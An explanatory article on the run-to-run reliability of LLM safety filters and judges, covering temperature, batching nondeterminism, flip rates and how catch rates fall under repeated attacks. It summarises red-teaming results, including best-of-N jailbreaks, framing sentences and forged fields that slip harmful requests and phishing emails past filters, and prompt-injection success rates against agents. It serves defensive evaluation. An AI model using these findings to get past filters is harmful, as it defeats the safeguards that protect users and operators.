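# How reliable are stochastic LLM-based defences under repeated sampling and adaptive inputs?

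## What is a stochastic LLM defence, and why do its verdicts vary?

Companies that build services on large language models (LLMs, programs that produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time) often add a second model solely to block harmful requests and replies. The defence, or filter, consists of this second model, its prompt and the threshold at which it blocks. A defence is stochastic if it can block an input on one run and pass the same input on the next, where a run is one execution of the defence on one input. A catch rate measured with a single run per input therefore doesn't show, for example, how likely a harmful message is to get through if someone sends it twenty times.

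### One message through a filtered service

When a user asks a chat service about mixing cleaning products, an input filter checks the question first. If the question passes, the answering model writes a reply, and an output filter checks it before the user has received all of it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used a separate classifier for each filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the question that led to it. It then split the work into a two-stage cascade. The first stage screens all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to a second stage that uses more compute. Only the second stage can refuse, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it.

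Each filter turns a score into an action by comparing it with a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for their second-stage classifier so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The threshold therefore depends on how many ordinary conversations the operator is willing to interrupt. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial judge called Jev with its vendor's recommended cut-offs, which send a message to review at a hazard probability of 0.35 and block it at 0.70. A message that scores 0.69 is sent to review and one that scores 0.71 is blocked, although the scores mean nearly the same thing. A small variation in the score therefore rarely matters unless the score is close to a cut-off.

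A generative judge, though, has no score and writes its verdict as text. The open models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a written policy and a piece of content, produce a chain of reasoning, and end with a conclusion. In Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, an added instruction makes the reply end in VIOLATION or SAFE, and ordinary code maps that word to block or pass. Such a judge still has a probability of blocking, but it appears only as a frequency over many runs.

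A classifier gives a verdict without generating text. ResponseGuard, which Na (2026) built to screen replies in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, computes one harm probability in a single pass through the network and compares it with a threshold. Many guard models fall between the two designs. They are language models that output only a verdict token, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes as next-token prediction of the label. An operator can either sample that token or compare its probability with a threshold. Using a threshold removes most of the randomness without changing the model.

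Li and colleagues could not get token probabilities for the general-purpose LLMs in their comparison, so they asked each one to write a probability into its answer. Such a number is generated text and can differ from run to run. Real services also mix designs. In some domains, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and passes only that content to a reasoning judge.

### Why the same input gets different verdicts

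The most familiar source of variation is sampling. At each step a language model computes a score z for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, with the temperature T controlling how peaked they are:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If a judge's verdict token is "block" with probability 0.8 and "pass" with probability 0.2 at T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of "block" from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so the judge blocks about 94% of the time. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token and so blocks every time. This removes the randomness but can make an error permanent. If "pass" has probability 0.55 for a harmful input at T = 1, the judge blocks that input 45% of the time at T = 1 but never at temperature zero.

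A seed, the number that starts the random generator, has a narrower effect: the same seed reproduces the same random choices, whatever the temperature.

Operators who rent a model often can't control the temperature or the seed. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails used a temperature of 0.001 for its input and output checks until OpenAI's reasoning models, which accept only a temperature of 1, rejected the setting (Pouyanpi, 2025, *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models*). According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature. For seeds, OpenAI promised only a "best effort", and a user wrote on its forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the newer programming interface has no seed setting.

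With a judge that reasons first, most of the sampling happens before the verdict. Write x for the input and c for one possible reasoning text. The chance of a block is then a weighted average over all the texts the judge might have produced:

P(block | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(block | x, c)

In the reasoning guard that Na examined, 99.8% of the verdict-token probabilities were at zero or one. These probabilities depend on one particular chain of reasoning, and a different chain might have led to a different verdict, although redrawing the chain changed only 2.5% of this guard's verdicts on text. Scores this polarised also leave no useful range for adjusting a threshold. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that any response can start with thinking blocks, whose content is omitted by default, so an operator using that model as a judge could see a verdict change without seeing the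 reasoning behind it.

#### What remains at temperature zero

Anthropic warns in its documentation that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". This is because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to a popular explanation, the order of addition varies because the parallel cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order.

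Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) showed that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. The usual forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, so a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same bits. Results vary because the server processes several users' requests together as a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the low-level routines (kernels) split their sums differently for different batch sizes. Other people's traffic therefore changes the last digits of a user's result, and occasionally those digits decide which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

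He's test used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero and asked it 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition the same at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The open-source serving engine SGLang has since added a deterministic mode based on the same principle, which its developers described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeds and batch-invariant kernels remove different sources of variation, so a judge that samples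 needs both for its output to repeat.

Rounding errors have fewer chances to affect a one-token verdict than a thousand-token essay. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured their effect on single predictions using 180 small text classifiers they had trained. At full 32-bit precision, changing only the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons. Under bf16, a 16-bit format, the same change moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Labels flipped only where the two leading classes were close, and they proved that a label cannot change unless the shift in probabilities is large enough to close the gap between them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, where numerical variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

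Kasa and colleagues also found an exception to the rule about close calls. Servers pad short messages to a common length, and some older model designs number the tokens from the start of the padding. The tokens in the same message therefore get different position numbers when the padded length changes. This flipped about a fifth of labels in the affected models, including confident ones. Two newer pretrained models that track position differently did not have the problem.

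Rounding differences can have a larger effect on judges that reason before giving a verdict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how tiny differences in early tokens lead to different chains of thought. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero, and answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

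However, a change in wording does not always change the decision. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether batching changes a model's refusals. It found rare flips but no overall effect, using a test that could detect an effect of 4.7 percentage points. The candidate flips disappeared under batch-invariant kernels. Rounding seems to be a real but minor cause of changed verdicts, mostly on borderline inputs.

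#### Changes nobody announced

A hosted model can also change from one week to the next. OpenAI says in its documentation that it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, and it includes a "fingerprint" code with each reply so that developers can notice changes. Microsoft, which resells the same models, says that some variability is not uncommon even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open model has performed differently at different hosting companies. The safety policy can change too. OpenAI uses its internal reasoning judge partly because staff can rewrite the policy in production faster than they could retrain a classifier.

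System updates can also change verdicts, though this is not randomness in the strict sense. Two runs on Monday may agree with each other and disagree with two runs a month later. Researchers who spread their runs over several weeks can easily mistake the effect of an update for random variation, which is a good reason to pin the version of every system, as Li and colleagues did.

### Who is repeating what

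"Ten runs" can mean at least three things in this literature. An attacker may send the same message ten times, which helps only if something in the service is random, since a filter with fixed verdicts treats every copy the same way. The attacker may instead send ten variants of the message, which can work even against a deterministic filter because each variant is a new input. Best-of-N, an attack method studied by Monteuuis and colleagues, generates many altered versions of a request and counts a success if any of them works, so a success may reflect chance, a weak spot found by searching, or both. Finally, the defender may run the filter ten times on one message and combine the verdicts, so the attacker's single attempt receives one decision.

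When a prompt is repeated exactly, the input filter gets the same text again, but the answering model may write a new reply, in which case the output filter judges different text.

Randomness enters a typical experiment in four places: the program that generates attacks, the answering model, the defence, and the scorer, which is the model researchers use afterwards to judge whether an attack succeeded. The scorer is not part of the defence, though the same software can fill either role. Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, is a defence in the study by Li and colleagues and the scorer in the one by Monteuuis and colleagues. Monteuuis and colleagues found that attack success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the scorer's temperature to zero, so it came entirely from randomness in the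 scorer.

Other experiments also mix several sources of noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) counted 81 prompts on which one model's behaviour seemed to flip at temperature zero, but at least 9 of those flips were scorer noise. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reran identical prompts without sampling and found that 6.3% of replies changed, which added a third source of noise to the two already expected, the attack search and the scorer. Storing one text and running the filter on it repeatedly would isolate the defence's own variation.

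### Catch probability, catch rate and false-alarm rate

The catch probability is the chance that a single run of the defence blocks a given harmful input. The bypass probability is one minus the catch probability. The catch rate is the share of a set of harmful inputs that the defence blocks, and it means little without the number of runs or attempts. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defence blocks. Here is an example of an invented filter run four times on each of five inputs.

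| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share of runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | block | block | block | block | 4/4 |
| B (harmful) | block | pass | block | block | 3/4 |
| C (harmful) | pass | pass | block | pass | 1/4 |
| D (harmless) | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0/4 |
| E (harmless) | pass | block | pass | pass | 1/4 |

Someone who tested this filter once could have reported a catch rate of 2/3 (run 1 or run 4), 1/3 (run 2) or 3/3 (run 3). The average over the four runs is 2/3. If a catch requires a block on every run, the rate drops to 1/3, because only A was blocked every time. The false-alarm rate is 1/2 on run 2 and 0 on the other three runs, for an average of 1/8.

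The last column only estimates the underlying probabilities, and four runs are too few to estimate them well. If runs are independent, an input with a true catch probability of 0.95 will be blocked in all four runs about 81% of the time, so the defence may sometimes miss A.

The average also doesn't show how the catches are spread across inputs. A second filter that always blocked A and B and always passed C would have the same average catch rate of 2/3. An attacker who kept resending B would never get past that filter, but B got past the filter in the table on the second try.

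## How often does a defence change its verdict on the same input?

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose verdict changes when someone runs the defence on them again. It rises with the number of runs. If a single run blocks an input with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and n runs include at least one disagreement with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence has a 0.95 probability of blocking an input on each independent run, and otherwise allows it, the chance that its verdicts differ is 9.5% over two runs, 23% over five and 64% over twenty. Published flip rates are based on anything from two runs to twenty or more, so a higher rate may only reflect more runs.

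### Flip rates of filters and judges

Li and colleagues measured flip rates while comparing how eight systems hold up under attack. The systems were Jev, five general-purpose LLMs acting as judges, Llama Guard 3, and Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier that looks for injected instructions. The researchers made 64,478 calls across four tasks: moderating user requests, spotting instructions hidden in a tool's output, choosing an agent's next action, and detecting phishing emails. For moderation and phishing, they sent 200 unattacked cases per task (half of them harmful) twice more and compared each new action with the original, giving 400 comparisons per system on each task.

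| System | Flip rate, input moderation | Flip rate, phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 0.0% |

The paper's main text gives a range of 4.0 to 8.6% for the LLM judges, but three of the phishing figures shown here, which come from its appendix, are below 4.0%. GLM-5.1 was the least consistent LLM judge on moderation and the most consistent on phishing, so a flip rate measured on one task may not carry over to another. The zeros do not rule out a low flip rate, because a system with a true rate of 0.5% would show no changes in 400 independent comparisons about 13% of the time.

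A consistent defence can also be inaccurate. Jev caught 62 of the 100 phishing emails and missed the same 38 on every run, while the GLM judges occasionally changed their verdicts but caught 77 to 81%. On moderation, Jev and the LLM judges all caught between 79 and 89% of harmful requests, but Jev had the highest false alarm rate, at 27% compared with 9 to 17% for the judges.

Studies have repeated runs on many other guard models, but they mostly report averages. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) ran each content filter five times on 1,100 harmful requests, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The average catch rates of Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian, WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service were stable to within 0.1 percentage points, and those of gpt-oss-safeguard and GPT-5.2 to within 0.6 points. Waibl and colleagues call this variation negligible,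 which is fair for ranking filters. Rates differed by up to 9.5 points from a single run about six months earlier, so something other than run-to-run randomness had a much larger effect.

A defence's block rate can stay the same even when individual verdicts change, because changes from block to pass can be offset by changes in the other direction. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), when an LLM judge compared the same pairs of answers again, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

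The averages allow a rough estimate of the flip rate. An input that is caught with probability p gets different verdicts in two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), and it adds half that, p(1 − p), to the variance of the number of catches. If N inputs flip independently and their average two-run flip rate is f, the standard deviation of the catch rate between runs is √(f/(2N)). For the five runs in *BELLS-O*, a margin of 0.6 points corresponds to a flip rate of about 5%, and a margin of 0.1 points to a few tenths of a percent at most. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but 5% is close to what Li and colleagues found for LLM judges. The guard models that write only a short verdict seem to flip far less, though one of them, xguard, had a margin of 0.9 points.

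Some judges tested on other tasks are also very consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) kept the judged answers fixed, so that only the judge could vary, and measured a flip rate of 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a lower bound, since a provider may return a stored answer instead of running the model again. In *VisualJevBench* (2026), an image-judging version of Jev flipped on fewer than 2% of unaltered images when it answered a question, chose an option or gave a score.

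### Why flips gather near the threshold

If a defence blocks an input with probability p, two runs give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99. Most flips therefore come from inputs with p near 0.5. In the study by Li and colleagues, Jev's severity score changed on 75% of repeated moderation cases, but its action changed on only 1.0%, because most of the score changes were small and far from a cut-off.

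A flip rate therefore depends on which inputs the researchers chose. Only 5 of the 79 harmful requests that Jev flagged in the moderation test scored within 0.2 of its threshold, so its 1.0% flip rate was measured mostly on clear-cut cases. *BELLS-O* deliberately left out borderline content. It also ran its jailbreak tests only once, and Waibl and colleagues warn that verdicts may vary more on jailbreaks because adversarial inputs tend to be closer to the decision boundary.

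An attack can move an input closer to the blocking threshold without getting it past the defence. One added sentence lowered Jev's average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, and the threshold for blocking is 2.0. No request passed, but a smaller random drop in the score would now let one through. Li and colleagues measured flips only on unattacked inputs, so the same systems may be less consistent on attacked ones.

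This also makes it harder to interpret the results of a search they ran on the 50 blocked requests closest to each judge's threshold. The search added stock phrases and allowed up to eight queries per request. It succeeded on 5 requests against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra, a gap they say could be chance. A request this close to the threshold may pass on one of eight queries by luck, so some of the 11 successes may not be due to the added phrases.

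### Refusals by the answering model

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* studied a related kind of variation, in whether a model with no separate filter refuses the same harmful request each time. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A scorer labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows how often the label differed among the five seeds at one temperature.

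| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Across all 20 settings, the average flip rate was 24.9%. This isn't comparable with the much lower rates for LLM judges, because Larsen's prompts had twenty chances to produce a different label and a change from refusal to partial help counted as a flip. The rate falls to 11.4% if partial help is counted as refusal and to 17.8% if it is counted as compliance. Some of the remaining flips are scorer noise.

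The unstable prompts were concentrated in a few subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts, 20% of misinformation prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The categories are approximate because they are based on keywords. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. This fits the idea that verdicts change more often when the decision is close.

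Larsen also found that prompts with more compliant replies were less stable. This correlation is partly arithmetic. The models refused most prompts nearly every time, so a prompt with a higher compliance rate is usually closer to an even split between compliance and refusal.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often a smaller sample of replies gave the same label as the majority of all 20. One reply matched the majority 92.5% of the time, three replies 95.1% and ten replies 97.8%. A single reply matched the majority label across five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures are somewhat too high because the smaller samples came from the same replies that determined the majority. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges comparing the quality of two answers needed 11 trials on average to match the majority verdict of 50 trials with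 95% probability.

A majority label describes typical behaviour, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from a persistent attacker. A prompt counts as refused even if 3 of a model's 20 replies were not refusals. Larsen found at least one compliant reply for 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs. Among those, the median expected number of tries before the first compliant reply was two. That median includes prompts that the models answered nearly every time, so it doesn't mean that a model that refuses a prompt will typically comply on the second try.

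### The flip rate as a baseline for attacks

Li and colleagues measured flips mainly to interpret their attack results. Their attack success rate is the share of initially flagged harmful inputs that pass once the attack is added. They argue that a 5% success rate is uninformative against a judge with an 8% flip rate. The success rate does need a baseline, since some flagged inputs would have passed on a second run without the attack. But the flip rate is the wrong baseline because it also counts flips on harmless inputs, changes from pass to block, and changes between block and human review, none of which help an attacker get harmful content through.

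The right baseline is the share of flagged harmful inputs that pass when repeated unchanged. Li and colleagues don't report this share, but their figures put an upper limit on it. If runs are independent, an input is as likely to go from block to pass as from pass to block, so on average at most half of all flips help the attacker. GPT-6 Astra's flip rate of 7.5% on 200 cases means about 15 changed actions per repeat. On average, at most 7.5 of these would be flagged harmful requests that passed, out of 79 flagged, so the baseline is at most 9.5%. It could be zero if all the flips were of other kinds.

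Repetition alone might explain one of their results. Claiming to be a researcher got 6% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra, which they call a "small but real" effect because its confidence interval, 1 to 13%, excludes zero. But repeating the same requests unchanged might let through anywhere from none to 9.5%, so the effect should be compared with that rate rather than with zero. It may be real, or it may be entirely noise. Separating the flips in their existing repeat runs by direction and type of input could narrow this down.

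Small effects can still be measured when the judge is noisy. If 2% of flagged inputs pass when resubmitted unchanged and 5% pass under an attack, the attack adds three percentage points, and a large enough test would detect that difference whatever the overall flip rate.

The choice of baseline hardly matters for the largest effects. One added sentence, which asked only for an abstract explanation of why someone might do the harmful thing, got 56% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9% past Jev. By the same reasoning, Jev's baseline is at most about 1.3%. When Li and colleagues reran this test for a follow-up experiment, the success rate changed by no more than two points for any judge. They note that passing such a message isn't necessarily a mistake, since an honest answer may do little harm.

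In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly on both of two preliminary calls. They also measured how often Jev answered those questions wrongly when the input was unchanged, a baseline that matches their criterion for a successful attack. This happened in 4 of 2,388 calls (0.17%), and the rates for eleven similar models were between 0 and 0.27%. The figure is a poor estimate of how often Jev changes its answer in general, because the preliminary calls removed many of the questions it answers inconsistently, and most of the reference answers were Jev's own stable answers from ten runs.

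The flip rate on identical inputs is a suitable baseline when the effect being studied is also a flip in either direction. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning alters a judge's verdicts on the behaviour of AI agents. The researchers ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, measured how often pairs of verdicts disagreed, and subtracted this baseline from the flip rate under rewording. Up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped beyond the baseline.

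Even then, subtraction can hide a real effect if the judge is very inconsistent. Suppose a change in wording raises the chance of a block from 0.5 to 0.9. Two runs with the old wording disagree half the time. A run with the old wording and a run with the new wording also disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), so subtracting gives zero, even though the bypass probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) encountered this problem when comparing 25 judges, and does not interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Comparing the bypass probabilities directly avoids the problem.

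### Stable filters that an attack still fools

A filter with no measurable flips on repeated inputs can still be easy to fool. Without an attack, Llama Guard 3 flagged 52 of the 100 phishing emails. Adding one sentence that presented the email as a training example made it miss 62% of those 52, leaving about 20 flagged. Llama Guard 3 never changed its verdict on a repeated phishing case, so the added sentence accounts for essentially the whole drop. The same sentence got no emails past Jev and between 0 and 28% past the LLM judges, while it made Prompt Guard 2 flag more injected instructions.

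Jev was equally consistent on phishing but had a different weakness. Forged data fields claiming that an earlier check had cleared the email got 19 to 29% of flagged emails past it, although similar forgeries got nothing past it on input moderation. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 4.0% of repeated phishing cases, and it let through 33% with the strongest forgery, only slightly more than Jev's 29%.

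## How does the catch rate fall when an attacker can try again?

If a filter blocks a harmful message with probability c and its runs are independent, it blocks the message N times in a row with probability cᴺ. At c = 0.95, that is 90% for two attempts, 60% for ten and 0.6% for a hundred. The attacker needs to get through only once, so the chance of success within N attempts is 1 − cᴺ. The first success takes 1/(1 − c) attempts on average, or 20 at c = 0.95.

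This formula applies to a single input. Using a test set's average catch rate as c gives the wrong answer unless every input has the same catch probability. Here are three invented filters with the same single-run catch rate.

| Filter | Catch probability | Two-run flip rate | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 for every input | 9.5% | 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.6% |
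| B | 1 for 95% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| C | 1 for 90% of inputs, 0.5 for the rest | 5% | 95% | 92.5% | 90% | 90% |

Repeated attempts eventually get nearly every input past filter A. They gain an attacker nothing against filter B and stop helping after a few tries against filter C. The results differ because of which inputs remain blocked. Inputs that pass easily get through early, so those still blocked after several attempts mostly have a high catch probability, c. The average of cᴺ is therefore never lower than the Nth power of the average c (a case of Jensen's inequality), so calculating from the average c can overstate how much an attacker gains by repeating.

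The flip rate on harmful inputs limits how much exact repeats can lower the catch rate. If a defence catches a given input with probability c, it catches it twice in a row with probability c² = c − c(1 − c), and two runs disagree with probability 2c(1 − c). The average catch rate over two attempts is therefore the single-attempt average minus half the flip rate. Each later attempt lowers the catch rate by no more than the second did, so ten attempts with the same input lower it by at most nine times half the flip rate. For a flip rate of 0.3%, roughly the estimate for most of the short-verdict guard models in *BELLS-O*, the drop is at most 1.4 percentage points. For gpt-oss-safeguard, with a flip rate of about 5%, it is at most 22.5 points, and less if the flips come from a few inputs.

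Researchers who have stored enough verdicts can estimate the catch rate directly from them instead of using the formula. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, taken from research on code generation. If a filter blocked an input on k of n runs, the chance that N verdicts drawn from those n are all blocks is C(k, N)/C(n, N), where C(k, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from k. The filter in the first section's example blocked its three harmful inputs on 4, 3 and 1 of four runs. For two attempts, the method gives 1, 1/2 and 0, which average to a catch rate of 50%. Squaring the average catch rate of 2/3 would have given 44%. N can't be larger than n, so estimating the effect of 1,000 attempts takes at least 1,000 runs per input.

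### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues developed SABER, a method that uses less compute to predict ASR@N, the share of harmful goals for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. They applied it to a whole pipeline made up of an attack program, an answering model and a scorer. The pipeline had no separate filter, but the same mathematics works for a filter's bypass probability.

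SABER gives every harmful request its own success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Depending on the parameters, the probabilities can cluster in the middle, near one end or near both ends. If attempts on the same request are independent, the share of requests that survive N attempts is

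1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The same quantity is easier to understand as a product:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. After j failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). This probability falls with each failure, because each failure is evidence that the request is hard. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the probability of success is 9.1% on the 1st attempt, 2.8% on the 11th and 0.4% on the 101st.

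| Attempts | ASR@N with Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if every request had a 9.1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost exactly 100% |

When N is large, the exact formula simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

The surviving share therefore falls as a power of N, much more slowly than the exponential cᴺ. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value. A smaller α means more requests are nearly impossible to get through, so attack success rises more slowly with extra attempts. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formula doesn't support it.

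The simplified formula also explains why Hughes and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), found that −log(ASR@N) followed a power law in N. They had fitted that curve to data without deriving it. Feng and colleagues show that it appears, with exponent α, whenever success probabilities follow a Beta distribution and ASR@N is close to 1. The chance that a given request is still blocked after N attempts falls exponentially with N, but the rates differ so much between requests that the average follows a power law.

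To use SABER, researchers make n attempts on every request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that usually worked best then starts from the measured success rate at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

In the example above, 26.4% of requests survive 100 attempts. The formula predicts that 10.5% will survive 1,000, and the exact value is 10.6%.

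Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using three attack programs, two answering models and two scorers. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Its largest average error for any of the twelve combinations was about 6 points. In one test with only ten attempts per request, it predicted an ASR@50 of 93.05%, and the true value was 93.3%.

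The baseline allows for differences between requests by putting each request's own observed success rate into the formula. But it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, yet an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The baseline was too low in eleven of the twelve combinations and exact in the other, where every request succeeded. Using each request's observed rate therefore underestimates the success of repeated attacks when N is much larger than n, whereas using the average rate overestimates it.

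The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

SABER assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from each block or a service that keeps track of earlier attempts. Its Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of succeeding, so the predicted ASR@N always approaches 100%. Filter C, for example, can never let through more than 10% of inputs, but a Beta curve fitted to its verdicts would keep rising toward 100%. The fitted parameters apply only to the requests and pipeline they were fitted on. If the scorer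 occasionally counts a failed attempt as a success, those errors also accumulate as N grows.

### Success rates in developers' reports

AI developers have begun to publish attack success rates by number of attempts. Most of these rates are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Each attempt is a different attack on a model, not a rerun of a filter on the same input, but the results still show that a formula based on the average can be badly wrong.

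Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan with government institutes and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and ran the others through their public services, which may have included additional safeguards.

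Older models did much worse. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

Anthropic also ran repeated attacks on Opus 5 agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web. The table compares the reported results with 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the average success rate per attempt and N is the number of attempts. The Opus 5 agent results are with extended thinking.

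| Test | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Prediction if all attempts were alike | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, injection benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
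| Opus 5, web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 9% (11 of 129 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, coding, with injection detectors | 200 | 0.18% | 30% | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

The prediction is too high in every row, most clearly for the computer-use test. About 15 of that test's 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% there and zero in the other thirteen. This is close to the pattern of filter B. Opus 4.8 had a similar pattern in the coding test, where 7% of attempts succeeded overall, but in 17 of the 40 scenarios all 200 attempts failed.

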